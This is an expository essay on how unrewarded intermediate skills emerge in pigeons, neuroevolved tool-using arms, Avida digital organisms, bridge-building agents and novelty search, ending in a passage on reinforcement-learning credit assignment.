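The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported in 1917 that a chimpanzee, after failing to reach a hanging banana, suddenly moved a crate towards it, climbed up and tore the banana down. He took such sudden solutions as signs of insight. In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) asked which earlier experiences would let a pigeon do the same.

They used food to teach the birds two skills separately. One was to push a small box towards a green spot, which moved from place to place. The other was to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana hanging above it. They also withheld food for pushes made when the spot was absent, until the birds stopped making them, and left each bird alone with the banana until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood elsewhere and there was no green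 spot.

Different birds had different parts of this training:

| Birds | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | all of it | all solved the problem, one only after 24 minutes, most of them under disruptive film lighting |
| 1 | all except giving up jumping and flying | jumped and flew at the banana, then solved the problem after about 7 minutes |
| 2 | climbing and pecking, with aimless pushing | pushed aimlessly; one stopped in the right place after more than 14 minutes |
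| 2 | climbing and pecking, no pushing | never pushed the box |
| 2 | pecking, no climbing | failed even with the box directly under the banana |

The first three fully trained birds looked back and forth between the box and the banana, then rather suddenly began pushing the box towards the banana. They stopped in the right place, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana. Epstein and colleagues had never rewarded a bird for pushing the box towards the banana, so the sequence was new, although the birds had spent weeks practising its parts for rewards. Handling the box belongs at the most direct end of the scale, but combining the two skills was never rewarded in training.

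They explained this without appealing to insight. A bird that pushes the box under the banana creates the situation in which climbing and pecking had brought food, so it then climbs and pecks. They admitted that they couldn't fully explain why the birds pushed the box towards the banana. Birds trained to push but not to peck the banana didn't push towards it until they had learned to peck it. Epstein (1987) later reported in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* that a pigeon could also combine four skills, opening a door to get at the box before pushing it.

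In *"Insight" in pigeons* (2013), Cook and Fowler repeated the basic experiment with two birds. One pushed the box around for 20 minutes and failed. Cook and Fowler realised they had not discouraged pushing when the target spot was absent, so the bird had probably learned to push until food arrived. After they added periods without the spot or any reward, and a two-second delay before the food, the bird solved the problem in 128 seconds. The other bird, trained this way before its first test, took 166 seconds. A small change in how they rewarded one skill seems to have determined whether the unrewarded combination appeared.

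Their second experiment tested whether the birds knew what the box was for. They trained birds to push two boxes equally well, one with a flat top and one with a funnel and metal bumps that made it almost impossible to stand on. A bird that understood the problem should have moved only the flat box towards the banana. One bird pushed both boxes and failed both of its tests. Another succeeded in all three of its tests, but it also moved both boxes, and in one test it spent more effort on the useless one. When only the flat box was present, this bird solved the task in 24 seconds.

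This is good evidence against Köhler's kind of insight in pigeons, though it comes from very few birds. A third bird barely touched either box, and Cook and Fowler never confirmed that it could solve the ordinary version. The birds had also learned to stand on other boxes but not on the flat box used in the test, and Cook and Fowler accept that practice on it might have helped the birds choose it. The criticism is about whether the pigeons understood what they were doing, not whether they put together a sequence nobody had rewarded. Cook and Fowler's own birds also put together such a sequence.

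## Evolved arm controllers that use and join tools

An evolved network's weights stay fixed during its trials, so the fitness formula is a complete record of what it was rewarded for. Finding out what a pigeon earned food for requires a record of weeks of training. Between 2011 and 2017, Yoonsuck Choe's laboratory at Texas A&M University published four studies that progressed from dropping markers to picking up a tool and then to joining two tools. The fitness formulas changed across these studies, and some of them rewarded much more than success.

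### Markers in place of memory

Chung and Choe began the series in 2011 with *Emergence of Memory in Reactive Agents Equipped with Environmental Markers*. They used feedforward networks, which have no looping connections and so keep no trace of earlier inputs. They let these networks drop markers and detect them later, then evolved them on two tasks, foraging for food and catching falling balls. On the ball task, which requires memory, the networks with markers did about as well as a fully recurrent network, which has loops.

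Mahato, Kaliyur and colleagues (2024), in *Use of External Markers by Reactive Agents*, returned to the ball task. An agent moves left and right along the bottom of an area 400 units wide while two balls fall from a height of 300, one three times as fast as the other. Five range sensors measure the distance to anything above the agent. By the time the agent has caught the fast ball, the slow one is outside its sensor range, so the agent must head for something it can no longer detect. Each network does the task twice, once with the fast ball on the left and once with it on the right. Its fitness is

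f = balls caught + 1 / max(total miss distance, 1)

where the total miss distance adds up how far the agent was, horizontally, from each of the four balls. The second term is small for most agents. One that catches both fast balls and then stays where it is misses each slow ball by about 140 units, which adds only 1/280, or 0.004. Nothing in the formula refers to markers, so two agents that miss by the same distances get the same fitness whether or not they dropped any. Dropping markers is therefore an instrumental skill that this formula does not pay for.

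The successful agents used markers in a few different ways. Many dropped them from the start when the fast ball was on one side and stopped once they had caught it. When the fast ball was on the other side, the same agents dropped only a few during the chase, so the markers on the ground differed between the two cases when the agent had to decide which way to go.

### How NEAT grows a network

Mahato and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, short for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies, as did all the arm studies. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published it in 2002. Most earlier methods adjusted only the weights of a network whose wiring the designer had fixed. NEAT changes the wiring too, as follows:

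1. Begin with a population of minimal networks, in which the inputs connect directly to the outputs with no neurons in between.
2. Test every network on the task and calculate its fitness.
3. Sort the networks into species according to how similar their connections are.
4. Decide how many offspring each species will have, choose parents from its better members and combine their connections.
5. Mutate the offspring. Most mutations change a weight, but some add a connection or insert a neuron into the middle of an existing one.
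6. Return to step 2 with the new generation.

Combining two networks is difficult when they have different wiring, because a connection in one may have no counterpart in the other. NEAT solves this by giving each new connection a serial number, called an innovation number. Offspring inherit the number along with the connection, so the algorithm can line up the connections that two parents share, even if one parent has grown much larger.

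Grouping networks into species protects new wiring. Inserting a neuron usually makes a network worse at first, because the surrounding weights suit the old arrangement. NEAT therefore divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, and gives each species offspring in proportion to its members' total adjusted fitness. Suppose one species has 40 networks with an established design and an average fitness of 0.5, and another has five networks with a new neuron and an average fitness of 0.4. Their adjusted totals are 0.5 and 0.4, so 25 of the next 45 networks will come from the old design and 20 from the new one, which gives the new design time to improve despite its lower scores.

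This gives an unrewarded change some chance of lasting until it becomes useful. But the protection applies mainly to changes in wiring, so a network that starts picking up tools because a few weights shifted benefits little.

Mahato and colleagues ran NEAT 150 times for each type of memory, with 200 networks and at most 100 generations per run. They tested marker-droppers, recurrent networks, and feedforward networks that also received delayed copies of their inputs.

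| Form of memory | Runs that produced a network catching all four balls | Average generation in which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped markers | 100% | 11 |
| Delayed copies of the inputs | 61–77%, depending on the number of copies | 47–53 |
| Recurrent connections | 36% | 59 |

The averages appear to include only the runs that succeeded, so the real gap is probably wider. Part of the gap comes from how the networks started. Marker-droppers had an output for dropping markers and two sensors for detecting them from the first generation, so they only had to evolve a use for them, while recurrent networks had to acquire their loops by mutation. Mahato and colleagues defend this starting design by pointing out that an animal could use its existing excretions as markers and its existing senses to detect them. In preliminary runs that allowed both markers and loops, the successful networks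 had at most one loop.

In a parallel result from reinforcement learning, *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proves that certain observations can reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. In its experiments, agents that could observe paths through space needed less memory to learn a good policy.

### Tool use with and without payment for pickups

Li, Yoo and Choe moved from markers to a jointed arm in *Emergence of Tool Use in an Articulated Limb Controlled by Evolved Neural Circuits* (2015). Yoo's doctoral dissertation, *Sensorimotor Aspects of Brain Function* (2018), gives the details. The arm had two joints and one tool, which attached on contact. The network had the same eight inputs and two outputs as in the later construction study. The tool was always within reach, but the target was within reach in only half of the trials.

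The experimenters built their fitness formulas from three quantities, each averaged over 100 trials of up to 500 steps:

- D = 1 − (average final distance from the target ÷ the largest possible distance)
- S = 1 − (average number of steps taken ÷ 500)
- T = the share of trials in which the arm picked up the tool

They tried each of the first two quantities alone and multiplied the quantities in various combinations. For each formula they evolved 100 networks for 120 generations, tested the best one on 1,000 new trials, and repeated the process four times. The table shows how often the arm touched targets that it couldn't reach without the tool.

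| Fitness formula | Out-of-reach targets touched |
|---|---|
| D | 18% |
| S | 32% |
| D × S | 29% |
| D × T | 94% |
| S × T | 90% |
| D × S × T | 94% |

Reams and Choe later cited this work, correctly, as proof that tool use can evolve without T, since every success in the table required a pickup. But the arms touched less than a third of the distant targets without T, and at least nine in ten with it. In the abstract of a talk posted by KAIST Electrical Engineering, Choe includes pickup frequency among the "very broad fitness criteria" that are enough for tool use, though T, which counts pickups, is narrower than that phrase suggests.

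The result for S alone is the most informative because a failed trial always lasts the full 500 steps. Picking up the tool and then missing the target therefore scores no better than staying still. D can reward a pickup indirectly, since an arm with a tool can get closer to a distant target. D alone still produced the lowest success rate, but four runs per formula are too few to rank D, S and D × S reliably. The arms evolved on S are the closest example in this series of tool use evolving when only success and speed counted. The easier half of the trials helped, because a network could improve its reaching there before it had any use for the tool.

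A control for chance would strengthen this result, since some of these arms may have swept across the tool by accident. Evolving the networks again without the two inputs that describe the tool would show how much of the 32% came from steering towards it. Yoo compared fitness formulas and types of wiring but reports no such control.

When T was part of the formula, it was multiplied by the other quantities, so an arm that never picked up the tool scored zero however many targets it touched. T also counted every pickup, whether or not the tool was needed. An arm that fetched the tool only for the distant half of the targets would have a T of about 0.5, while one that fetched it every time would have a T of 1.

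Including T in the formula appears to have made the arms worse at reaching near targets. Yoo reports overall success rates of around 50% without T and around 70% with it. Since half the targets were out of reach, these figures imply that the arms touched roughly 70 to 80% of the near targets without T, but only about half of them with it. Yoo also observed that arms evolved on D × T mostly went for the tool first, even when the target was within reach. Arms whose formula included speed as well as T could go straight to a near target, but their overall success rates were no better.

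### Paying for the right number of tools

Freitag and Choe removed the incentive for needless pickups in *Analysis of Tool Use Strategies in Evolved Neural Circuits Controlling an Articulated Limb* (2016). According to Reams and Choe, the new fitness formula used distance, speed, the number of successes, and the difference between the number of pickups a trial required and the number the arm made. The networks evolved a nearly optimal strategy for deciding when to use the tool, but this time the formula rewarded them for making that decision correctly.

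Reams and Choe adopted the same idea in 2017 for the arm that can join two tools:

fitness = D × S × R × T

D and S again measure closeness and speed, and R is the share of targets touched. Trials last up to 600 steps. T is now the share of trials in which the arm picked up exactly as many tools as the target required. A target requires no tools if the bare arm can reach it, one if it is between 180 and 260 units away, and two if it is farther. Reams and Choe scaled each factor between 0.5 and 1, so a network's fitness lies between 1/16 and 1.

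T alone can therefore give one network twice the fitness of another that is equal in every other respect. Smaller differences also matter. Suppose the scaling is linear and two networks each touch 40 of 100 targets, with the same speed and average distance. If one picks up the right number of tools in 40 trials and the other in 80, their tool factors are 0.7 and 0.9. The second network's fitness is then 29% higher, although it is no better at touching targets.

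Suppose the arm fails two trials with the target at 300 units. In one, it never moves. In the other, it joins both tools but finishes just as far from the target. The second trial earns as much credit in T as a successful trial earns in R, though success also improves D and S. This puts joining two tools near the direct end of the scale, although the phrase "broad fitness criteria" may suggest otherwise.

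The obvious check is to evolve the networks again without T. The 2015 study did this only for the use of a single tool, and its T counted any pickup, not the right number. Every run in the 2017 study used all four factors, and nobody seems to have published a comparison without T for construction since. The result is hard to predict, because removing intermediate rewards can make a complex skill disappear, as it did among Avida's digital organisms. A strict test would also remove D, which rewards the first pickup when the target is far away, and use only S and R.

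The laboratory's later work on tools instead rewarded intermediate steps. Yoo designed the dragging task and the staged rewards that Nguyen and Choe also used. Yoo argued that an agent exploring at random would be very unlikely to earn a reward given only at the end.

### Six arrangements of tools

Reams and Choe varied where the tools could lie. They defined the regions by what the arm can reach with no tool, one tool or two, and the table gives these regions as approximate distances from the shoulder. The target lies between 118 and 260 units away in C1 and between 50 and 340 in the other variants.

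| Variant | Where the tools lie | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | one tool, 50–180 | always solvable, with no joining |
| C2 | 50–180 and 50–260 | some trials are impossible from the start |
| C3 | 50–180 and 118–260 | always solvable, but taking the wrong tool first can make the other unreachable |
| C4 | 50–180 and 180–260 | the arm can only take the nearer tool first |
| C5 | 50–118 and 118–180 | the arm must take the nearer tool first if it needs both |
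| C6 | 118–180 and 118–260 | taking one tool never puts the other out of reach |

A trial in C2 is impossible when the target requires both tools and both are closer than 118 units. Picking up either tool lengthens the arm, and the other tool is then too close for the arm to touch.

Reams and Choe evolved networks on every variant except C5, which they reserved for testing. They did this because networks in preliminary runs on C5 had tended to avoid any tool between 118 and 180 units away unless they already held one, a habit that works well on C5 but badly on the other variants.

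They ran NEAT four times for each of the other five variants. Each run had 100 networks and lasted 100 generations, with 100 random trials per network, or a million trials per run. They then tested the fittest network from each of the 20 runs on C1 to C5, using 300 target positions, 100 for each number of tools required, and repeated the test five times.

The networks that evolved on C1 are the most interesting for studying unrewarded skills. They had never encountered a second tool, so T could not have rewarded them for joining tools, yet some joined two when the test provided them. They had earned credit for picking up a single tool, so this resembles what the pigeons did when they combined skills that had each earned food into a sequence that had never been rewarded.

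In this simulation, joining tools is a fairly small step beyond picking one up, because the second tool attaches on contact just as the first does. After the first pickup, the two inputs for the nearest tool describe the remaining one, so the problem is almost the same as before, but with a longer arm. A network that had learned to fetch a tool for a distant target might fetch a second one because the target was still too far away. But all the networks did better on C1 than on the variants with two tools, so a second pickup was not automatic.

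Networks that evolved on C6 did best on every test and those that evolved on C2 did worst, both on average and when Reams and Choe compared only the best network from each variant. Reams and Choe conclude that including trials that are bound to fail gives no advantage. This is plausible, since an impossible trial does little to distinguish better networks from worse ones. But in C2, unlike in C6, both tools can also lie close to the shoulder, where the arm may pick them up by accident on its way to a near target.

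The geometry of C6 may explain much of its success. No tool lies closer than 118 units to the shoulder, and taking either tool leaves the other within reach, so a network can make a poor first choice and still solve the trial. In C4, too, the first pickup always leaves the second tool within reach, and networks from C4 did better on average than those from C3, where the first pickup can put the second tool out of reach. With four runs per variant, this pattern is only suggestive.

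C3 networks tended to go for the target before any tool, while C4 networks prioritized picking up tools. The fitness of C4 networks rose early, probably because taking both tools every time works for most targets. When the target was close, they often avoided picking up a tool but usually missed the target anyway. Reams and Choe suggest that the signal from the unused tool interfered with the networks' reaching. C6 networks improved later but were almost equally successful at all distances.

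Because tools attach automatically, a network doesn't have to learn to grasp them, but it must steer around any tool it doesn't need. The credit for picking up no tools was therefore partly a reward for avoiding obstacles.

### Do the networks plan?

Reams and Choe recorded the activity of a network's hidden neurons (those between its inputs and outputs) while the arm joined two tools. Several neurons changed their activity just before or after a pickup, and again before the hand reached the target. Reams and Choe take this as a sign of "active planning". Yoo found similar changes in one of the 2015 networks. Some of its neurons responded when the arm turned towards the tool and later towards the target, and others responded when the hand reached the tool and the target.

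These changes can occur without a plan. The nearest tool's position is among the network's inputs, so a neuron that tracks the distance to the tool will change before every pickup. At pickup, the hand's position jumps by the length of the tool and the inputs switch to the other tool, so many neurons are likely to change then too.

A simple rule could produce the whole sequence. If the target is out of reach, the arm goes to the nearest tool; otherwise, it goes to the target. With the target at 300 units, an arm following this rule takes one tool, takes the other because the target is still out of reach, and then touches the target. It does not plan for the second tool before it has the first.

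The rule does require the network to keep track of how far the arm can reach, and none of the eight inputs directly indicates how many tools it holds. Loops in the network could store this information, which may explain why the 2015 arms relied on them so heavily. With a formula that counted speed twice and also included pickups, the arms touched 81% of all targets when NEAT could add loops and 53% when it could not. However, a network could remember that the arm is now longer without having planned to lengthen it.

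The inputs also limit what a network could plan. At the start of a trial, it receives the position of only the tool nearest the hand, so it cannot compare the two tools. To choose between them, it would have to move the hand closer to the other tool while remembering where the first one was.

C5 is the best test of whether the networks do anything like this, because the simple rule fails there whenever the target requires both tools and the hand starts nearer to the outer one. Networks from C6 took the right tool first more often than chance. Reams and Choe conclude that evolving on C6 enables a network to recognise which tool it can use to get the other. But networks could reach both tools in either order in C6, so there was little selection pressure for this ability. A fixed preference for tools close to the shoulder would also produce the right order in C5, without any comparison.

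In *Evolution of Tool Use Behavior*, Schäfer, Bergfeldt and colleagues (2007) evolved tool use of varying complexity in simulated robots that did not learn during their lifetimes. They concluded that tool use does not necessarily depend on reasoning. Yoo describes the agents as predators that chased evasive prey on a grid and picked up tools that improved either their senses or their movement.

A better test of planning would compare trials in which the network's current inputs are the same but the tool it is not sensing lies in different places. The arm would first have to pass close enough to each tool to sense it. If its next move then depended on where the unsensed tool was, the network would have to be using remembered information about that tool. Experimenters could also switch off the neurons that seem to anticipate a pickup and see whether the arm still takes the tools in the right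 order. Reams and Choe proposed giving the network separate outputs for picking up and dropping a tool, which would let experimenters distinguish a choice to take a tool from an accidental touch.

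## Why useful intermediate steps matter in evolution

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) evolved computer programs with and without rewards for the simpler abilities that lead up to a difficult one. Almost half of the populations evolved the difficult ability when the simpler ones were rewarded, and none did when they weren't. A comparison of this kind is missing for tool construction.

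### Programs that copy themselves

The Avida software maintains a population of small programs called digital organisms. Each program is a loop of instructions from a set of 26, and it copies itself by running them. The copying is imperfect, so some offspring differ from their parents. Every population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing, which left room for mutations to build something new.

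In Avida, each new copy of a program replaces its parent or a neighbour, so programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. There is no formula for ranking programs and picking parents. Running an instruction uses one unit of energy, and a program can increase its energy supply by performing logic functions on strings of 32 bits (ones and zeros). AND, for example, takes two strings and outputs a 1 wherever both have a 1. A program gets no energy for a function unless all 32 output bits are correct.

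Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, does any logic. It gives 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. To perform other functions, a program must combine nands with instructions that move data around. A function that needs at least *n* nands multiplies the program's energy supply by 2ⁿ:

| Functions | Fewest nands needed | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
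| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU, short for "equals", outputs a 1 wherever the two inputs match. The shortest program for it that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. A program receives the factor for each function only once, but the factors multiply, so performing all eight simpler functions increases its energy supply by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, before any reward for EQU.

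### Three payment schemes

Lenski and colleagues varied which functions earned energy and kept everything else the same.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The middle row combines 36 schemes with ten populations each, covering all eight ways to leave out one simpler function and all 28 ways to leave out two. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, so it didn't depend on any particular function or pair of functions. The drop from 46% to 34% may be chance.

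Neither chance (P < 4.3 × 10⁻⁹) nor a smaller search is a plausible explanation for the bottom row. These populations tested about 21.5 million different genomes each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded, because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. But there are 26⁵⁰, or about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰, possible genomes of exactly 50 instructions, and all 50 populations together tested only about a billion genomes.

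EQU might still evolve this way, since zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The smaller genomes may also have contributed to the failure. In the successful populations, genomes had usually grown before EQU appeared, and EQU depended on between 17 and 43 instructions. Removing the rewards for simpler functions may therefore have removed selection for keeping a long genome, as well as for keeping the simpler functions themselves.

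The experiment also leaves a large gap between its conditions. Every scheme in the middle row rewarded at least six of the eight simpler functions, so we can't tell from the results how few would have been enough.

### The route to EQU

Avida records every ancestor, so the researchers could trace one successful population step by step, counting a step whenever an offspring differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it.

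The mutation at step 110 destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this genome, but the next mutation in one of their lines of descent produced EQU. The program that performed EQU lost that ability when the researchers reversed the step 110 mutation, so the harmful mutation had been necessary for it.

The researchers then disabled the program's 60 instructions one at a time. EQU depended on 35 of them, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions. The last mutation completed a mechanism that had mostly evolved through selection for other functions. The simpler functions were stepping stones, earlier abilities from which a small change could produce a more complex one.

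Other populations took very different routes of 51 to 721 steps, although 16 mutations would have been enough in principle. The immediate parents of the first EQU programs could perform between four and eight of the simpler functions. A single mutation then produced EQU in 19 of the 23 populations, and two simultaneous mutations produced it in the other four. These mutations often damaged other functions, and 20 of the 23 final changes would have reduced fitness if EQU had not been rewarded. The evolution of EQU therefore depended on rewards for the final result as well as for the earlier steps.

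### Several unpaid changes or one paid change at a time

The mutation rates help explain why payment for simpler functions made so much difference. When a program copies itself, each instruction has a 0.0025 chance of changing into one of the 25 others. A particular change at a particular place therefore occurs about once in 10,000 copies. If 3,600 programs each make one copy per generation, the average waits are as follows:

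| Particular changes needed in one copy | Chance per copy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 3 generations |
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 28,000 generations |
| 3 | 10⁻¹² | 280 million generations |

A run lasted about 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's copying speed. Suppose a skill requires 16 particular changes. If each change is beneficial as soon as it appears, the waits add up to about 45 generations, though it would take longer in practice because each change also has to survive and spread through the population. If all 16 had to appear in the same copy, the chance would be 10⁻⁶⁴ per copy.

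This calculation exaggerates the difficulty of evolving EQU without rewards for intermediate steps, because many different programs can perform it. Unrewarded changes also don't have to occur in the same round of copying. A harmless change can survive by luck until the next one occurs, and even a harmful one can last for a while.

Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, estimate how often a harmful change and a second change that makes it useful will become established together. If the first change reduces fitness by a fraction s, it lasts for about 1/s generations. If the two changes arise at rates μ₁ and μ₂, useful pairs accumulate at a rate of about

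μ₁μ₂ / s

compared with about μ₁ for a single change that is useful by itself.

With both rates at 10⁻⁴, a particular pair of mutations whose first member reduces fitness by 3% would arise about once every 800 generations in a population of this size. If the first mutation halved the program's fitness, as the loss of NAND did, the wait would be about 14,000 generations, nearly a whole run. These waits are for one particular pair, and a program has many possible pairs. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation in the step just before it.

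Barton and Zuidema caution that mutation rates per site are much lower in most real organisms than in these programs. If the rates were a thousand times lower, single mutations would be a thousand times rarer and pairs a million times rarer. The programs also reproduced asexually, so mixing with another parent's genome could not separate a useful pair. Even under these favourable conditions, the populations crossed short gaps between useful steps but never evolved EQU without rewards for simpler functions.

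### Was the deck stacked?

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by studying a complex function, EQU, that could be built from simpler functions that were also useful. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions were not rewarded.

This is a good answer if the question is whether natural selection can produce complex features. The researchers also rewarded every logic function of one or two inputs except ECHO, which needs no nands, rather than selecting a convenient path to EQU.

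However, the reply doesn't show that useful intermediate steps are common, either in nature or in the tasks that designers give to artificial agents. Barton and Zuidema see the crucial issue as which variants are within reach and how fit each one is. In Avida, the experimenters largely settled this when they wrote the reward table. The rewards they chose double with each extra nand, which gave programs a strong incentive to move on to harder functions.

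An agent with a coarse success criterion has no such table. An intermediate step can still spread, but only if it helps the agent succeed in a situation that already counts towards its score.

### Building a bridge when stones earn nothing

Robinson, Ellis and Channon (2007), in *Neuroevolution of Agents Capable of Reactive and Deliberative Behaviours*, tested this idea with a simulated agent that must cross a river to reach a resource on the other side of a 20 × 20 grid. The agent drowns if it walks into the water, but it can pick up stones from the ground, and each stone it drops in the river turns one cell of water into grass. The grid also contains deadly traps. Fitness depends only on reaching the resource, so the agent earns nothing for picking up stones or building part of a bridge.

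Each agent has a small neural network whose weights evolve. The network's inputs indicate what the agent is standing on and whether it is carrying something. Its outputs mark each type of object as attractive, repellent or neutral, and control picking up and dropping. A second network, which the designers fixed in advance, guides the agent towards attractive objects and around repellent ones. Evolution therefore has to determine only when a stone should be attractive, not how the agent walks to it.

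Robinson and colleagues first evolved agents on a map with a river two cells wide. Every agent scored zero, so selection could not favor any agent over another and the search was random. They then tested each agent on three maps. The first already had a bridge, the second had a river one cell wide, and the third had the original river. Each map an agent solved added 100 points to its fitness.

The agents evolved through tournaments in which three agents competed and the worst was replaced. The researchers stopped each of 15 runs once 80% of the agents tested could solve the maps. The agents reached that level on the first map after an average of 5,700 tournaments. The two river maps took an average of about 99,000, ranging from 13,000 to 437,750.

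Bridge building is an instrumental skill in this experiment, and agents received no reward for its intermediate steps. After solving the first map, populations changed little for a long time, until an agent that could cross a river appeared by chance, so the skill didn't develop through a smooth series of improvements. The easy map had already selected for avoiding traps and heading for the resource, which left less to discover by chance.

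The one-cell river also allowed a clumsy solution. Some agents were attracted to both the water and the resource, and kept dropping stones at the river until they happened to get across. This method could not earn a full score on the wider river. Agents that learned to fetch stones only until the bridge was complete could solve both maps.

After evolution, the researchers gave successful agents a wider river and, when the agents were halfway across, moved a wall of traps into their path. The agents finished the bridge in another direction. This is a useful transfer test, although much of the agents' success comes from the fixed network, which recalculates the route whenever the map changes.

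### When one solution gets in the way of another

*Discovering and Maintaining Behaviours Inaccessible to Incremental Genetic Evolution* (Borg, Channon and Day, 2011) made the task harder. Agents had to solve each of five maps before trying the next, with rivers from zero to four cells wide. The number of stones fell from 20 on the first map to none on the last. To solve the last map, an agent had to find two rare objects, A and B, and put both on the same water cell to make a kind of raft.

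The raft would have worked on the earlier rivers too, but it had no advantage over a bridge there. A population that had learned to build bridges had no reason to start collecting the two rare objects, which were useless without each other.

Borg and colleagues ran 15 populations under each of three conditions, for up to five million tournaments:

| Condition | Solved map 4 | Solved map 5 |
|---|---|---|
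| Evolution, with random errors when copying genes into the network | 93% | 0% |
| Evolution, with a higher mutation rate instead | 87% | 0% |
| Evolution with copying errors, plus imitation | 33% | 33% |

In the last condition, each new agent adjusted its network to imitate its better parent, so a lucky error could survive as learned behaviour without being in the genes. These populations were worse at the fourth map, but 5 of the 15 solved the fifth, compared with none of the 30 populations without imitation. If imitation made no difference, a split like this would occur about once in 400 such experiments.

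Thirty failures are compatible with a success rate of nearly 10%, so Borg and colleagues go too far in describing the task as impossible for this kind of genetic evolution alone. In *Analysis of Social Learning Strategies when Discovering and Maintaining Behaviours*, Jolley, Borg and Channon (2016) later tried five ways of choosing whom to imitate, with 100 populations for each. Between 5% and 15% of populations solved the last map, even when the teacher was a random agent or a very young one. This confirms that imitation can lead to the raft, but all of these populations learned by imitation, so the original 30 failures are still the only evidence for the claim about evolution alone.

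In *Incremental Neuroevolution of Reactive and Deliberative 3D Agents*, Stanton and Channon (2015) moved the original river task into a simulation with realistic physics. Their agents had four jointed legs and had to learn to walk as well as build bridges. Stanton and Channon also added an opening level with scattered food worth one point per item, so the agents were now rewarded for moving around, but still not for handling stones.

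Graded levels made river crossing possible but not reliable. All 20 runs produced agents that could walk to the resource. At the end of evolution, 13 runs produced at least one crossing of a river four cells wide, but agents succeeded in at least 20% of their attempts in only four runs, and no run reached 40%.

The order of the levels also matters. In related experiments, Stanton (2017) found in *Simultaneous incremental neuroevolution of motor control, navigation and object manipulation* that steadily increasing the difficulty could make populations forget earlier abilities or lose any useful differences in fitness. Repeatedly returning to the full range of difficulty worked better than either a steady increase or starting with the hardest task.

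### Looking for something new

A designer can arrange easier levels only after working out which abilities might lead to the goal. The obvious measure of progress often leads away from it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To get free, you first have to push them further in, which looks like the opposite of progress. The paper calls a problem deceptive if following the fitness score is unlikely to lead to the goal in a reasonable time.

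Stanley (2014) gives another example in slides on innovation. People had arrived at a picture of a skull by selecting images that interested them for other reasons. When an evolutionary algorithm instead favoured images similar to the skull, the typical results were terrible even after 30,000 generations. The images that led to the skull didn't look like one, so a more accurate measure of similarity would have made the results worse.

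Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal during selection. It keeps an archive of earlier behaviours and favours candidates that do something different. *NOVELEAT*, a paper on combining this method with ordinary fitness, gives the score for a behaviour x as its average distance from the k most similar behaviours found so far:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Suppose novelty search scores a robot in a maze by the average distance, in metres, from where it stops to the three nearest earlier stopping places (k = 3). The robot scores 3 if those places are 2, 3 and 4 metres away, but only 0.2 if they are 10, 20 and 30 centimetres away. Selecting robots by how close they get to the exit can fill a population with robots stuck in a nearby dead end. Under novelty search, that dead end becomes less rewarding as more robots stop there.

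In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, novelty search found successful robots after significantly fewer trials than selection by closeness to the goal. It also produced two-legged walkers that travelled significantly further. Lehman and Stanley don't consider the method a cure-all. The designer must also make an important choice about which differences between behaviours count.

The simulated arm shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a novelty score recorded only where the hand finished. A bare arm can't reach more than 180 units from the shoulder, so the first arm to pick up a tool and stretch out would score highly, wherever the target was. The score would reward picking up the tool even though it doesn't measure tool use, much as the curiosity module did in the trap-tube task. Success with novelty search is therefore not evidence that rewarding the final result is enough.

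### Why the arm had an easier start

A program got no reward for EQU until it had all 32 bits right. The arms that learned to join tools could improve their scores long before they reached a distant target. If target distances were spread evenly between 50 and 340 units, the arm without a tool could have reached about 45% of the targets.

The ability to reach nearby targets also helps in reaching distant ones. Reams and Choe observed that their networks tended to move the hand to the right distance first and then turn it to the right angle. This works with no tool, one tool or two, so selection on easy targets could improve a skill that harder targets also required. In Avida, the instructions for simpler functions similarly contributed to EQU, but only when those functions were rewarded.

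The arm's fitness also rewarded near misses, because it was graded by distance from the target, whereas an almost correct EQU scored no better than a completely wrong one. This measure can still be misleading, because the arm may have to move its hand away from the target to fetch a tool.

The near targets alone may have been enough for single-tool use to evolve, since it evolved even in the 2015 arms that were scored only on speed. Those arms needed only a small step, because a single contact attached the tool. Joining two tools takes another contact, and the arms that managed it had also earned credit for picking up tools.

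## How reward training reaches steps that earn nothing

Reinforcement learning adjusts individual actions rather than copying whole networks, so it needs a way to work out which earlier actions helped produce a later reward. This is called the credit assignment problem. For example, if the arm earns a point only for touching a target at 300 units, it may touch the first tool hundreds of steps before it earns anything.

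### From reward to return

The usual approach judges an action by all the reward that follows it. This total is the return, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, define from time t as

Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …

Rₜ is the reward at time t, and γ is the discount factor that also appears in the shaping formula. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the arm needs three steps: take the first tool, take the second tool, and touch the target. If only the last step earns a point, the returns from the three steps are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the first pickup has a high return although it earns nothing itself.

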